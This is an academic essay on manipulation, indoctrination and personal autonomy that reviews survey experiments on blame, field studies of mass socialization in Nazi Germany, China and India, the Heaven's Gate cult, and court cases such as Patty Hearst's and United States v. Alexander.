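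Among 78 participants, average blame for the workers was 5.32 out of 7 after the accident but 4.35 when the government had planned everything, a medium-sized difference of about 0.6 standard deviations. In a second study, with 334 participants, the government always planned an attack, but in one version the workers raided a different village from the one it intended. Participants blamed the workers slightly more in that version (4.27 against 3.89). This result conflicts with De Marco and Cyr's verdict on Sally's second, unintended victim.

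Phillips and Shaw also tried to find out why the plan lowered blame for the workers. The best explanation was participants' belief that the government had made the workers attack. Participants didn't seem to be shifting blame from the workers to the government, because their ratings of how badly the government had behaved didn't explain the result. They also didn't think the shortage itself had more influence when someone had planned it.

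Part of the difference in how people see Ines and Vera could therefore come from the planner alone. It is less clear whether the planner should make this difference. In both versions, the workers were equally hungry, heard the same news, and could have refrained just as easily. The result fits the view that being subject to another person's will reduces freedom, but it is a mistake if only the workers' own abilities and options matter.

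Murray and Lombrozo (2017), in *Effects of Manipulation on Attributions of Causation, Free Will, and Moral Responsibility*, separated planning from bypassing. Their seven experiments used six stories and had 480 participants each after exclusions. In one story, a tourist on top of a skyscraper drops something that lands in a businessman's coffee. The businessman jumps up and knocks over the table, and another man hits his head and dies. One experiment compared a tourist who has every feature of a manipulator with a pigeon that drops a nut. The other six tested the features one at a time.

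The table gives average ratings for the person in the businessman's position across all six stories. Each average combines ratings of responsibility, free will, blame and causation on a seven-point scale.

| Feature of whoever starts the chain of events | Rating without it | Rating with it |
|---|---|---|
| Is a human being | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Acts on purpose | 4.0 | 3.6 |
| Foresees how the other person will react | 3.9 | 4.2 |
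| Intends that reaction | 5.8 | 5.5 |
| Also intends the death | 5.4 | 4.9 |
| Gives the other person the desire to kill by a drug or similar means | 5.4 | 3.6 |
| All of these together | 5.7 | 3.5 |

The ratings in the first three rows are low because the businessman doesn't mean to hurt anyone in those stories, while in the others he means to kill Cedric. None of the first three features made a statistically significant difference. Both intentions had small effects, and the drug had a much larger one. In the stories where the businessman means to kill, only the drug or similar methods brought his average rating below the midpoint of the scale.

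Murray and Lombrozo also found in several experiments that participants held the tourist less responsible when the businessman meant to kill, although nothing the businessman did could have influenced the tourist's earlier decision. Manipulation can't explain this effect, so the small effects of intention may occur whenever two people aim at the same result. Bypassing was different because it lowered the victim's rating far more than anything about the victim lowered the manipulator's.

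However, the comparison that isolates bypassing has a weakness. The drug makes the businessman "desperately want to kill someone", so readers may think he could hardly resist. Without the drug, he is a man who would rather kill somebody than be scalded by hot coffee, which reveals an appalling character. Both details would make the drugged man seem less to blame even if bypassing didn't matter. The drug also works within moments on an adult, so the result applies more to Ines than to Vera. Vera's parents shaped her surroundings and gave her reasons, hoping she would turn out a certain way. Judging by the table, that hope would make little difference to how people see her.

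### Community training and ordinary childhoods

Adam Feltz put all four of Pereboom's cases to participants. According to Murray and Lombrozo, ratings of free will, responsibility and blame differed significantly between direct implantation of desires, genetic programming, community training and ordinary determinism. Björnsson reports that, on a seven-point measure of free will, Plum averaged 4.28 when scientists had programmed him and 4.91 when his community had trained him. Participants therefore saw training as less of a threat to freedom than programming, and on average they leaned towards calling the trained Plum free.

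The ratings don't refute Pereboom's third premise, which equates these two cases, because people can respond to differences that don't matter. But he can't defend the premise by saying everyone reacts to the two cases the same way.

Feltz also found that participants excused Plum less when a brain tumour had influenced him than when a person had. However, Latham and Tierney, in *The Four-Case Argument and the Existential/Universal Effect*, mention a then unpublished study by Björnsson in which an infection reduced ratings as much as a manipulator did. So it is unsettled how much more people excuse a victim whose mind has changed when a manipulator caused the change.

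Latham and Tierney's own experiment tests a feature that earlier studies had overlooked, which is how many people the influence affects. Plum is the only manipulated person in his world, whereas determinism would affect everyone. They call an influence existential if it affects at least one person but not everyone, and universal if it affects everyone. They recruited 400 people and kept the 273 who passed their checks. Participants read about Katie, whose upbringing since birth has taught her to make decisions that almost always benefit her. Her upbringing gives her a desire to kill Mr. Plum, and she identifies with this desire and acts on it. Upbringing determines only Katie's behaviour in one version and everyone's behaviour in another. Two further versions replace upbringing with the past and the laws of nature.

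When Katie was the only person whose upbringing determined her behaviour, 54 per cent of participants agreed that she killed of her own free will, and the average rating was 4.60. When everyone's upbringing determined their behaviour, 93 per cent agreed and the average was 5.72. Ratings of moral responsibility rose less, from 5.41 to 5.82. The versions about the laws of nature showed the same pattern, and whether upbringing or the laws of nature determined behaviour made no detectable difference.

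Katie's childhood is more like Vera's than Bill's is, because nobody raised Katie to commit this killing. Ines resembles Katie in the version where only Katie's upbringing determines what she does, since what happened to Ines happens to nobody else. Readers may see Vera as an ordinary person with ordinary freedom if they compare her with others in her town, where almost every girl had the same upbringing, but as a special case if they compare her with women elsewhere. This prediction goes beyond the experiment, which varied how many people's upbringings determine what they do, not how many girls learn the same lesson.

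The effect may also come from the study's design. The version with only one affected person calls Katie "essentially a normal woman, but unlike everyone else", which could suggest that something is wrong with her. Latham and Tierney also excluded participants who didn't accept what the story said about determination. They did this after assigning people to the versions, so the people left in each group may have differed to begin with.

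Latham and Tierney don't think they need to show that people are right to care about scope, because Pereboom's argument is already weaker if determination by factors beyond Plum's control doesn't fully explain why people excuse him. They add that scope may matter in principle if responsibility depends on our practices of blaming and excusing, since in those practices we don't treat a condition shared by everyone the same way as one that affects a single person. This is harder to accept for oppressive upbringings, because a lesson that leaves one girl less able to govern herself still does so when every girl in town is taught it.

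Surveys about bad childhoods have had mixed results. Faraci and Shoemaker's survey about JoJo, the tyrant's son, didn't seem to support Wolf's explanation of why people excuse him. Michael Gill and Stephanie Cerce found that people blame a wrongdoer less after learning how he became the kind of person he is. People who learned his history thought he was just as free when he acted, but had less control over who he had become. This is hard to reconcile with Sripada's view that people don't care where someone's basic values came from.

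### What the surveys leave open

These studies mainly measure judgments of free will, responsibility and blame, which can differ from judgments of autonomy. Participants don't treat free will and responsibility as the same thing. In Sripada's first study, they gave the scripted Bill an average of 3.9 for free will but 4.8 for responsibility. When Katie or her counterpart was the only one affected, the averages were 4.47 and 5.19, but the two ratings did not differ significantly when everyone was affected. Latham and Tierney suggest that some participants may hold a person responsible because blame could improve her behaviour, not because she deserves it. Asking only about responsibility makes the damage that people see in manipulation look smaller. Questions about autonomy might reveal a larger or different effect.

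The statements about Bill's deeper self come closest to measuring whether participants think a value is his own. In Björnsson's survey, average agreement that the killing conflicted with his deeper self was 1.9 when his hatred arose by chance and 3.3 when Dr. Z had raised him. The second figure is clearly higher but still below the midpoint, so on average participants leaned towards thinking that the killing expressed the real Bill, even when Dr. Z had secretly planned his childhood to produce it.

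We can't assume that they would say the same about a deferential wife. Björnsson cites work by Newman, Bloom and Knobe, who found that people tend to count the feelings and beliefs they approve of as part of someone's true self. Participants' own view of deference may therefore affect whether they say that both Ines and Vera want it deep down or that neither does. Answers could also differ by country. Phillips and Shaw, like Murray and Lombrozo, recruited only people in the United States, and people with an upbringing like Vera's may see it quite differently.

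Even a perfect survey couldn't establish that the majority is right. Most people could agree that Vera governs her own life because they have never imagined her living differently. Surveys are more useful for correcting philosophers who appeal to what everyone thinks, and for identifying what a judgment depends on. If people excuse Ines only because somebody planned her preference, a philosopher who excuses her because the change bypassed her judgment can't cite their reaction as support.

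Few experiments compare the two kinds of history directly. Feltz's comes closest, but both of his manipulated Plums are killers, and neither had earlier values that somebody overwrote. In a better test, half the participants would read about a woman who prefers to defer to her husband, and half about a woman who prefers equality. Within each half, the test would vary separately whether she acquired the preference overnight or during childhood, and whether anyone planned it. Participants would judge whether the preference is her own, whether she runs her own life, and whether she is to blame for what she does. They would also give their own views on marriage. If the childhood version seemed worse only when the woman had learned deference, people would be objecting to what her parents taught her rather than to their shaping her values.

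## Field and natural experiments on deliberate mass socialization

Pereboom stipulates that a community's training made Plum selfish and that Plum was too young to prevent it. Economists have studied how much power real teaching has over people's values by comparing people who were taught differently for reasons largely unrelated to what they already believed. In a field experiment, researchers assign people to groups at random, while in a natural experiment they compare groups created by something like the date of a school reform.

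### Influence without a curriculum

Children learn much of what they believe about men and women from people who have no plan to shape those beliefs. Dhar, Jain and Jayachandran (2016), in *Evaluating a School-Based Gender Sensitization Program in India*, found that a child was about 15 to 20 percentage points more likely to hold a discriminatory view about gender if a parent held it. Classmates' average attitudes had an association of similar size, and mothers' attitudes mattered more than fathers'. The difference is far below the 100 points that would result if children simply copied their parents. Parents and children also share a village, a religion and an income, so the parents' teaching may not explain all of the resemblance.

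Television can change such views without anyone intending it. Jensen and Oster (2009), in *The Power of TV*, followed individuals in rural India for three years while cable television was spreading. After cable arrived, people reported less acceptance of domestic violence against women and less preference for sons. More girls enrolled in school, and women had fewer births, mainly because they spaced them further apart. Jensen and Oster estimated that some of these effects were as large as those of about five years of education. Cable wasn't randomly assigned to villages, so the result depends on their argument that the villages that got it weren't already changing faster than the others.

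The broadcasters were presumably trying to attract viewers rather than make marriages more equal. Jensen and Oster suggest that television had its effect by exposing people to other ways of life, of which Vera has seen very few. If so, women raised much like her reconsidered within a few years of seeing an alternative. But viewers may also have imitated characters they admired, or learned which answers sound modern to an interviewer. Learning what to tell interviewers wouldn't fully explain the changes in schooling and births, but the study doesn't show whether viewers reconsidered their views or imitated what they saw.

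### Schooling under Nazism

The Nazi government tried to plan nearly everything a child heard about Jews. Schools taught racial ideology in every subject. The Hitler Youth was compulsory, and its official instruction handbook devoted 45 of its 105 pages to race. Most of this was done openly, although the regime also embedded its message in films and books.

Voigtländer and Voth (2015), in *Nazi indoctrination and anti-Semitic beliefs in Germany*, looked for lasting effects in national surveys from 1996 and 2006. Their sample was about 5,300 people in 264 towns and cities, all with German parents and grandparents. They counted people as committed antisemites if they chose one of the two most hostile answers, on a seven-point scale, to each of three questions, such as whether Jews have too much influence in the world. About 10 per cent of people born in the 1930s met this definition, more than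 double the share among those born in the decade before or after. Among everyone not born in the 1930s, 3.6 per cent met it. After adjusting for education and other characteristics, the estimated difference between the 1930s group and everyone else was 5.8 percentage points.

It is harder to say which part of a Nazi childhood had this effect. Children born in the 1930s also lived through war and defeat, and there was no comparison group of German children the same age who went to different schools. Voigtländer and Voth found no extra rise in antisemitism in cities with more radios, cinema seats or Nazi party members. They conclude that schools and youth organizations, which reached children everywhere, probably mattered most. This explanation is plausible, but it doesn't separate the effect of the lessons from the effect of pressure to conform.

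The effect was larger in places where voters had supported antisemitic parties between 1890 and 1912. Voigtländer and Voth attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to accept what fits one's existing beliefs. Alternatively, children in those places may have met fewer adults who contradicted the school. Alfons Heck, a former Hitler Youth member whom they quote, thought his generation had no chance unless their parents were brave enough to resist. The two explanations differ for autonomy because children influenced by confirmation bias are still using their judgment, however badly, but have little to judge with if they never hear an objection.

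The same survey also contains evidence about socialization that no government planned. Even among people born after 1945, antisemitism was more common where those parties had done well before the First World War. Families and neighbours seem to have passed antisemitism on for decades after schools stopped teaching it, much as Vera's family passed on deference.

People who grew up under Nazism had half a century afterward to change their minds, most of them in a democracy with a free press. Some clearly didn't. About nine in ten of those born in the 1930s were not committed antisemites when surveyed, but nobody knows how many of them had been in 1945, so they may have changed their views or never held them.

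### New politics textbooks in China

Between 2004 and 2010, almost every Chinese province introduced new high school politics textbooks, but not all in the same year. Students who started school one year later than their neighbours could take an entirely different course. The Ministry of Education stated the government's purpose openly in a 2001 document, writing that schooling should form "a correct worldview" in students.

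Cantoni, Chen and colleagues (*Curriculum and ideology*, 2017) surveyed nearly 2,000 undergraduates at Peking University in 2013. They compared neighbouring year groups in provinces that had just switched textbooks with the same year groups in provinces that had not. This removes the effects of lasting differences between provinces and of nationwide changes.

Students who had used the new books trusted officials more, thought bribes less necessary, rated China as more democratic and were more sceptical of free markets. The shifts were around 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations. Cantoni and colleagues calculated the share of students who held an intended view because of the new course, among those who would otherwise have lacked it. This share was 8 per cent for the median question and above 20 per cent for more than a quarter of the questions. The course had no statistically significant effect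 on national identity, and support for protecting the environment moved slightly in the opposite direction to the one intended. The effects were about as large among students who had left school several years earlier as among recent leavers.

This study shows more than the German one about how the influence worked. Students reported no significant change in teaching methods, so the difference probably came from the content of the books. Some of that content was factual. The word "election" appeared twice in the old books and 120 times in the new ones, and students who used the new ones were more likely to know that China holds elections for village heads and People's Congress representatives. Learning this gives someone a reason to think China is somewhat more democratic than they had supposed. But the new books also taught the much more contestable claim that political participation without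 the Communist Party's leadership inevitably becomes disorderly. Cantoni and colleagues think both kinds of content may have mattered but can't separate their effects.

Students also had a reward to work toward. Teachers continued to prepare them for the university entrance exam, largely by having them memorize the textbook. Both groups had this incentive, so the comparison doesn't show whether the new books would have changed anyone's mind without an exam.

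The effect of the books did not differ significantly between students who followed foreign media and those who didn't. This is weak evidence that other sources of information did not protect students, because students choose their own media and the survey was small for this kind of comparison.

Only 18.6 per cent of the university's undergraduates responded. The effect could be larger among them than elsewhere because they had excelled at learning textbooks, or smaller because their university has a reputation for liberal views. Some may have given politically safe answers, although 65 per cent rated their trust in local government at the middle of the scale or below.

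### Classes on gender equality in India

Breakthrough, an Indian human rights organization, designed a school programme whose stated purpose was to change how adolescents think about gender. Its facilitators held 27 sessions of 45 minutes over two and a half school years, starting when the pupils were in grades 7 and 8. In one session, pupils listed who did which chores at home. When it became clear that women and girls did most of them, the facilitator asked why, and whether that was fair. The class also discussed why women cook at home but men cook in restaurants, where the work has more status.

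In *Reshaping Adolescents' Gender Attitudes*, Dhar, Jain and Jayachandran (2021) randomly assigned 150 of 314 government schools in the state of Haryana to receive the programme. They surveyed about 14,000 pupils three and a half months after it ended and again two years later. At the first survey, pupils in the programme were 0.18 standard deviations more supportive of gender equality than pupils in the other schools, a little over a third of the usual gap between girls and boys. This was equivalent to reversing about 16 per cent of the views that opposed equality. At the second survey the difference was 0.16, though by then it was twice as large for boys (0.22) as for girls (0.11).

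Pupils might only have been telling the visitors what they wanted to hear. To check this, Dhar and colleagues asked them before the programme whether they had improbable virtues, such as never being irritated when people ask for favours. Pupils who claimed many such virtues gave more egalitarian answers in general, but the programme's effect on them was no larger than on other pupils. The evidence from pupils' behaviour was weaker. Girls in the programme were 3.1 percentage points more likely to apply for a college scholarship, a result of borderline significance, and pupils were not significantly more likely to sign a public petition against dowry.

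*Reshaping gender attitudes in India through schools*, an eight-year follow-up, reports that the effect on attitudes had shrunk but not disappeared when the participants were about 20. The women said they had more personal autonomy, but they had not stayed in education longer, married later or become more likely to work. The participants' younger siblings and the fathers of participating boys also had more egalitarian attitudes, although the programme was not aimed at them.

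A woman who values equality but lives much as before may still hold that value autonomously. Dhar and colleagues point out that a boy can decide to do more housework, but a girl who wants to do less needs her family to agree. She lacks the power over her circumstances that Oshana requires for autonomy.

The results of another Indian programme, Meena Manch, look more dramatic. It uses radio, comics and discussion groups built around the stories of a nine-year-old girl. In *How a simple school program is reshaping the future of India's women*, Jha and Singh report that young women who took part were 7 percentage points more likely to be in paid work and 19 points more likely to have finished higher secondary school. They found no important change in boys' attitudes. But they compare girls who took part with girls who didn't, and girls who were more ambitious or had more supportive parents may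 have been more likely to join. The Haryana experiment avoids this problem because the researchers randomly chose which schools took part.

The sessions in Haryana offered pupils reasons more clearly than cable television or the other curricula did, but the facilitators also openly endorsed equality, and Breakthrough had hired them partly for their lively teaching. A thirteen-year-old can adopt an opinion because she likes the person who holds it. The comparison schools had no sessions, so the experiment measures the effect of the whole programme and can't isolate the effect of the arguments.

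### Teaching equality and teaching deference

A government could use the same 27 sessions, with equally friendly facilitators, to teach girls to defer to their husbands. Like the Haryana programme, this would be a plan to change children's values, and it would be compulsory in practice. Parents in Haryana could keep their children out of the surveys but had no formal way to withdraw them from the classes. If planning were enough to make teaching indoctrination, both programmes would be indoctrination. Openness doesn't distinguish them either; Nazi teachers, for example, were open about what they wanted children to believe.

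If equality is right and deference is wrong, a school has a good reason to teach equality rather than deference. But on a procedural theory, the two lessons affect children's autonomy differently only if the children learned them in different ways.

One such difference is whether pupils could disagree. A boy might tell the class that his mother should do the housework because his father works in the fields all day. A facilitator could discuss his argument or shame him for it. Dhar and colleagues measured what pupils believed afterwards, not how facilitators treated those who objected. If a class on deference also welcomed objections, the two programmes would be equally good in this respect.

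The two cases also differ in what the children hear elsewhere. Before the programme, about 80 per cent of the boys and 60 per cent of the girls in Haryana thought that a woman's most important role was to be a good homemaker. The classes therefore gave them a second view to compare with a familiar one, whereas Vera's school repeated what her family and church had already told her. But a class on deference would also give children a second view if their town already believed in equal marriage.

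But variety isn't enough. A school that introduced racist lessons in a tolerant town would widen the range of opinions its pupils heard, but few people would say that improved their education, partly because racial biology is false and children can't check it. The Indian sessions also used factual claims, for example that children do better when their mothers have more education, and it matters whether such claims are true. Misinformation damages a child's judgment whatever values it supports. A class on deference could still avoid false claims, encourage argument and compete with other views. By these procedural standards it would be education, though we might have good moral reasons to oppose it. Haji and Cuypers would look instead at whether it undermined the girls' responsibility for what they did as adults.

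The egalitarian programme may also be getting harder for pupils to notice. According to Breakthrough (2026), 6,250 schools in Punjab now cover gender equity within English and social studies lessons. Dhar and colleagues suggest that indirect methods might work even better than explicit discussion, for example assigning stories about powerful women. A pupil in a class about gender knows that someone is trying to persuade her and can be on her guard, but she may not notice this when she reads a story for English homework. If the story works only because she doesn't notice, its influence is covert in Colburn's sense, and the programme has become more effective by giving her less opportunity to assess it. Stories about contented, obedient wives can also influence pupils in this way.

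### What average changes cannot tell us

All of these studies compare one kind of upbringing with another, because the children in the comparison groups also got their values from someone. The effect of 0.18 standard deviations therefore measures what about twenty hours of classes added to everything else the pupils heard, and it doesn't show that upbringing has little influence. But the results also differ greatly from Plum's training, which always succeeds, since about five in six of the views that the Indian programme tried to change remained afterwards.

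We also can't infer from an average effect whether anyone formed a value autonomously. Suppose two girls in Haryana stop believing that wives should stay at home. One has thought about her aunt's life and decided that the arrangement was unfair to her, while the other wants the facilitator's approval. Both add equally to the programme's measured effect. A third girl argues in every session and keeps her traditional view. She adds nothing to the measured effect, although she may have used her judgment more than either of the others.

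Researchers could learn more about this by adding other measurements.

| What researchers could do | What they could learn |
|---|---|
| Tell former pupils who designed the lessons and why, then ask for their views again | Whether the value depends on their not knowing where it came from |
| Show former pupils and a comparison group the same strong evidence against the view | Whether the lessons made it harder to reconsider |
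| Ask pupils for the best argument against their own position | Whether they learned to weigh reasons or only learned a conclusion |
| Interview the same people before and after they move somewhere with different customs | Whether they revise their values when other ways of life become available |
| Teach the same material by discussion in some schools and by recitation in others | Whether the method matters apart from the content |

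The second and fourth of these would be most relevant to Vera, since the main worry about her is that she can't reconsider. Someone who keeps her view after meeting people who live differently may be unable to question it, or she may have considered their way of life and found it unconvincing. Researchers would also need to ask her why she kept it.

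## Cult members and defendants in case histories and court decisions

Unlike the school studies, case histories follow particular people over months or years. Some of the best known are about adults who joined cults or were held captive by kidnappers. Their values changed more slowly than Ines's but much faster than Vera's formed. When such people break the law, courts have to decide whether their history excuses them. Courts face a similar question about defendants with violent or deprived childhoods.

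### Heaven's Gate

In *Unlearning Agency*, Metz (2025) examines Heaven's Gate, an American cult whose members believed they could become their true alien selves and travel by spaceship to what other people call heaven. The group warned newcomers that they would have to give up every human need and attachment. Members received new names, usually three consonants followed by "ody", and identical gender-neutral clothing. On missions outside the group, a partner supervised their phone calls and conversations. A notebook specified how to do every task, down to the size of a pancake and the way to twist spaghetti around a fork. Members had to speak in an even, gender-neutral voice, and the leader, Marshall Applewhite, mocked a man who sounded too excited and too masculine.

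The group also banned sex. In 1994 and 1995 several men had themselves castrated to end their sexual desires. Applewhite had not demanded this, and the men were so eager that they flipped a coin to decide who would go first. When the first operation went wrong, the group stopped until it found doctors willing to do the rest. Later, 39 members took their own lives together. The evening before, they had all ordered the same meal and eaten it in the same way.

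A psychiatrist who assessed one of the men found no sign of psychosis and considered his wish for castration "authentic" and "long-standing". On Frankfurt's theory, the men look autonomous, because they wanted the operation and seem to have wanted that desire to move them. Metz thinks they were still impaired, because the group had put them through what he calls a reverse agential education, or unlearning agency. Parents normally teach children that their choices matter and that they will be held responsible for them. Heaven's Gate trained adults to stop believing they were competent to make decisions. It also trained them to stop thinking of themselves as separate individuals, until they wanted not to have preferences of their own.

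Losing trust in one's own judgment differs from having one value replaced by another. In Mele's example, the philosopher Beth is brainwashed into loving her work more than she did, but she can still trust her judgment and form new preferences. Restoring her old values would repair the damage. A Heaven's Gate member who was given back his old attitude to sex would still be looking for somebody to tell him what to do. Metz thinks such a person has to relearn that he can decide. Some cult members have begun to do this through something that belonged only to them, such as secret phone calls to a friend or music the group had banned.

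Ines is like Beth in this respect. Vera can't have unlearned what she never learned, but she could have ended up in a similar state. Metz allows that people can lose their sense of agency in one area and keep it in another. Vera might run the church fundraiser with confidence and still believe that she isn't the kind of person who decides about money. But if she trusts her own judgment about whether to keep deferring, she hasn't suffered this kind of damage, however traditional her upbringing.

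Metz says that members were harmed by how they acquired their beliefs, not by what they believed, so a group with ordinary beliefs could do the same harm. But the harm consists largely of a particular belief, that they aren't fit to decide for themselves. A man who came to distrust himself as deeply after an illness would be just as impaired. This makes Metz's account closer to the weak substantive theories, which require some trust in one's own judgment, than to a historical theory.

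It is also unclear whether the castrated men fit the description. They volunteered for something their leader had not demanded, and the group persisted after the first operation failed. Metz accepts that they could still work out how to achieve a goal, but he thinks they no longer felt qualified to question the goal itself. The rule about pancakes makes that plausible, but people can also follow strict rules for reasons of their own. As Metz says, a nun who has taken a vow of obedience can still assess her convent's plans for herself.

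### The dispute over brainwashing

Scholars disagree about whether brainwashing happens. Metz reports that some sociologists and scholars of religion consider the idea discredited, because every real attempt at total mind control has failed. One of them, Benjamin Zeller, interprets the behaviour of Heaven's Gate members as an expression of sincere religious belief, drawn partly from New Age and evangelical Christian sources. Many people left the group, which also fits this view, especially as the group gave some of them money to go home.

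Benjamin Zablocki and Alexandra Stein defend the narrower claim that these methods can keep existing members in a group, even though they can't produce instant converts. Zablocki's evidence is that people become less likely to leave the longer they stay, because leaving would bring greater emotional and financial losses. Stein describes how a leader isolates followers and alternates love with fear until they depend on him. Former members also say that they lost themselves. One said she gave up everything that made her who she was, so gradually that she didn't notice. Another thought of the process "like a purge" and welcomed it.

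The falling departure rate is weaker evidence than it seems. If the doubters leave in the first year, the remaining members will be more committed on average, even if the group does nothing further to them. The testimony is harder to dismiss because, according to Zablocki, none of the witnesses he quotes had belonged to an anticult group that might have coached them.

The two sides are partly answering different questions. Zeller's evidence suggests that members meant what they said, and Zablocki's suggests that leaving became very hard. Both can be true, as with Copp's Mr Lonely if he sincerely adopts a cult's values under pressure he hasn't noticed. Leaving would be hard for Vera too, since she could lose her home, her church and most of her friends. This gives her a strong motive not to re-examine her beliefs, though it doesn't make them insincere.

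### The trial of Patty Hearst

In February 1974 a small armed group called the Symbionese Liberation Army (SLA) kidnapped Patricia Hearst, a nineteen-year-old from a rich and famous family. As Ferzan recounts in *Patty Hearst Reconsidered*, they kept her blindfolded in a closet. Two months later she announced that she had joined them and taken the name Tania. On 15 April she took part in an armed bank robbery in San Francisco. A month after that, she fired an automatic rifle at a shop in Los Angeles so that a companion whom a clerk had caught shoplifting could get away. When the authorities caught her in September 1975, she gave her occupation as urban guerrilla.

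Hearst's trial for the robbery lasted eight weeks and involved some 73 witnesses, according to the Northern District of California's *United States v. Hearst* (1976). Her defence was duress, which requires a well-grounded fear of imminent death or serious injury and no opportunity to escape. She testified that her captors had abused her physically and sexually and threatened to kill her unless she took part. Psychiatrists for the defence said the SLA had coerced her, while the government's experts said she had robbed the bank voluntarily. The jury convicted her, and the judge sentenced her to seven years in prison. The Ninth Circuit upheld the conviction in *United States v. Hearst* (1977). President Carter commuted her sentence after she had spent less than two years in custody, and President Clinton pardoned her in 2001.

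A defendant who claims duress says that she kept her old values and obeyed out of fear, whereas one who claims brainwashing says that her captors changed her values and she acted on the new ones. The Ninth Circuit allowed the jury to treat the shooting in Los Angeles as evidence against duress, because someone whom the SLA had forced to rob a bank might have been expected to escape when she had the chance. But a sincere convert would also have stayed and fired, so the evidence that most damaged Hearst's defence is also what we would expect if her captors had brainwashed her.

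Ferzan treats the verdict as an implicit rejection of brainwashing as well. But duress was the only legal argument open to Hearst, so the jurors could have believed she was a genuine convert and still convicted her.

She may also have changed her mind in a more ordinary way. The journalist Jeffrey Toobin, whose history Ferzan draws on, thinks the SLA was too disorganized to indoctrinate anyone. On his account, her kidnappers liked to talk, some of what they said made sense to her, and she went back to her old life when that suited her better.

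Ferzan compares Hearst with Angela DeAngelis, another of the bank robbers. DeAngelis was a head cheerleader from the New Jersey suburbs who became political at college through street theatre. Ferzan asks why her beliefs were any more her own than Hearst's were. One answer is that DeAngelis, unlike Hearst, could have walked away from any of the conversations that changed her. The legal philosopher Michael Moore suggests excusing Hearst because she had no fair chance to test her new beliefs against the rest of her character. This is a good reason to excuse a robbery ten weeks after the kidnapping, but a weaker reason to excuse what she did a year later, since by then she had been free to leave and had declined an offer to take her home.

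### A defence for people whose values others have changed

When the jury convicted Hearst, no reported American or English case had accepted brainwashing as a defence. Richard Delgado, a legal scholar, proposed such a defence in *Ascription of Criminal States of Mind* (2012, first published in 1978). Most crimes require mens rea, or a guilty state of mind. Delgado argued that the mens rea of a victim of coercive thought reform isn't truly her own, and that we should attribute it to her indoctrinators. He thought courts could keep the defence narrow, because it would apply only after outrageous treatment that other people could observe.

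Joshua Dressler replied that people aren't excused just because their intentions came from an outside source. If someone indoctrinated a man into environmentalism and he then killed polluters, we would still hold him responsible. Dressler also argued that if brainwashed people lack a real choice, the same might be true of people who grew up in a ghetto. To treat similar defendants alike, courts would have to either keep the existing rules or consider every kind of environmental influence. Delgado (1985), in *Rotten Social Background*, agreed with him about people who grew up in a ghetto and explored a defence for people from severely deprived backgrounds.

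American law treats hypnosis differently from other kinds of outside influence. The Model Penal Code, a 1962 set of model rules that many states have drawn on, lists conduct during hypnosis or resulting from hypnotic suggestion as not voluntary, along with convulsions and movements during sleep. Criminal liability requires a voluntary act.

Suppose that Ines and Vera each sign a tax return they know to be false, because their husbands ask them to.

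| Rule or proposal | What it requires | Ines | Vera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duress | Fear of imminent death or serious injury | No defence | No defence |
| Model Penal Code on hypnosis | Conduct that results from hypnotic suggestion | A defence only if the manipulator used hypnosis | No defence |
| Coercive persuasion, as Delgado proposed in 1978 | An intent that coercive indoctrinators imposed | Possibly a defence | No defence |
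| Deprived background, as Delgado discussed in 1985 | A background that removed or greatly reduced her choice | No defence | A defence only if her childhood was severe enough |

Under the existing rules, both women are guilty unless Ines's manipulator hypnotised her. Robinson (2011), in *Are We Responsible for Who We Are?*, explains that both of Delgado's defences fail under traditional theories of excuse because the offender's understanding and self-control were working normally at the time of the crime. In this respect criminal law resembles a structural theory of autonomy, since guilt depends mostly on the defendant's state of mind when she acts and not on how she came to have it.

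The hypnosis rule is an exception, and its limits are unclear. It sets no time limit, so it might cover a man who acts on a desire years after a hypnotist gave it to him, even if he has wholeheartedly endorsed it ever since. The rule would not apply if a surgeon had given him the same desire.

The law can also be stricter than public opinion. *Indoctrination and Social Influence as a Defense to Crime* describes Richard Tenneson, a patriotic farm boy from Minnesota who volunteered for the Korean War. Chinese forces captured him and used abuse and rewards to turn him into a committed communist who refused to go home. Most Americans oppose punishing soldiers like him, but the law offers these soldiers no defence.

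### Murdock's childhood

The phrase "rotten social background" comes from a lawyer's closing speech in the case that led to the D.C. Circuit's *United States v. Alexander* (1972). In June 1968, five white Marine lieutenants and a woman met three Black men in a Washington hamburger shop. One of the white group used a racial insult, and two of the Black men, Gordon Alexander and Benjamin Murdock, drew guns. The shooting killed two Marines and seriously wounded another Marine and the woman. A jury convicted Murdock of murder, and the judge sentenced him to twenty years to life.

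Delgado describes the childhood that the defence relied on. Murdock grew up in Watts, a poor district of Los Angeles. His father deserted the family, and he had little money or attention. He learned from racist treatment to fear and hate white people. A psychiatrist testified that this background had damaged his ability to control himself, but declined to call him mentally ill. The trial judge told the jurors that the case was not about Murdock's background and that they should consider only whether he met the legal test of insanity.

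The appeal court found no error in this. Judge David Bazelon dissented, arguing that the jury might have acquitted Murdock if the trial judge had let it consider the testimony fully. Bazelon later wrote that punishment is just only if the defendant's mental and behavioural controls were intact and society had treated him well enough to be entitled to condemn him.

Only the condition about controls concerns Murdock's agency. A society that neglected someone as a boy may have no standing to blame him as an adult, even if he had complete control over what he did. Similarly, according to some arguments Delgado considers, law is a bargain, and people who never received its benefits are excused from its obligations. If such an argument succeeds, it excuses the defendant without showing that poverty damaged his ability to choose.

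Murdock's lawyer argued that he lost control for a moment, whereas the claim about Hearst was that someone had brainwashed her into values that were not her own. Vera has no trouble controlling herself, so a defence like Murdock's would not apply to her.

### Proof, numbers and public safety

Many of the objections to these defences are practical, and one is the difficulty of proof. Experts could not agree about Hearst even though everyone knew when her captivity began and who was holding her, and the effects of a childhood are harder to trace. Stephen Morse, who debated Bazelon in a law review, pointed out that many poor people obey the law, that some rich people break it, and that crime often rises when the economy improves. He accepted that poverty and crime go together but denied that poverty causes crime. His examples count against the idea that poverty always leads to crime, but poverty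 could still have greatly reduced a particular defendant's choice.

Another concern is how many defendants could use a defence based on deprivation or brainwashing. Delgado wrote that the vast majority of the more than one million people in the American correctional system came from the poorest class. Very few defendants have spent weeks blindfolded in a closet. A brainwashing defence is therefore easier to limit, but that doesn't mean brainwashed people have less control than people from deprived backgrounds.

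Public safety raises a different problem. A hospital can hold a defendant acquitted by reason of insanity for as long as he remains ill and dangerous. But Murdock's own psychiatrist thought that Murdock's irresistible urge disappeared once he had acted on it, so there would have been no continuing illness to justify holding him. Bazelon found it unacceptable to release such defendants, detain them as a precaution or psychologically reprogram them. Reprogramming would replace a man's character without his consent, which is close to what the manipulator did to Ines.

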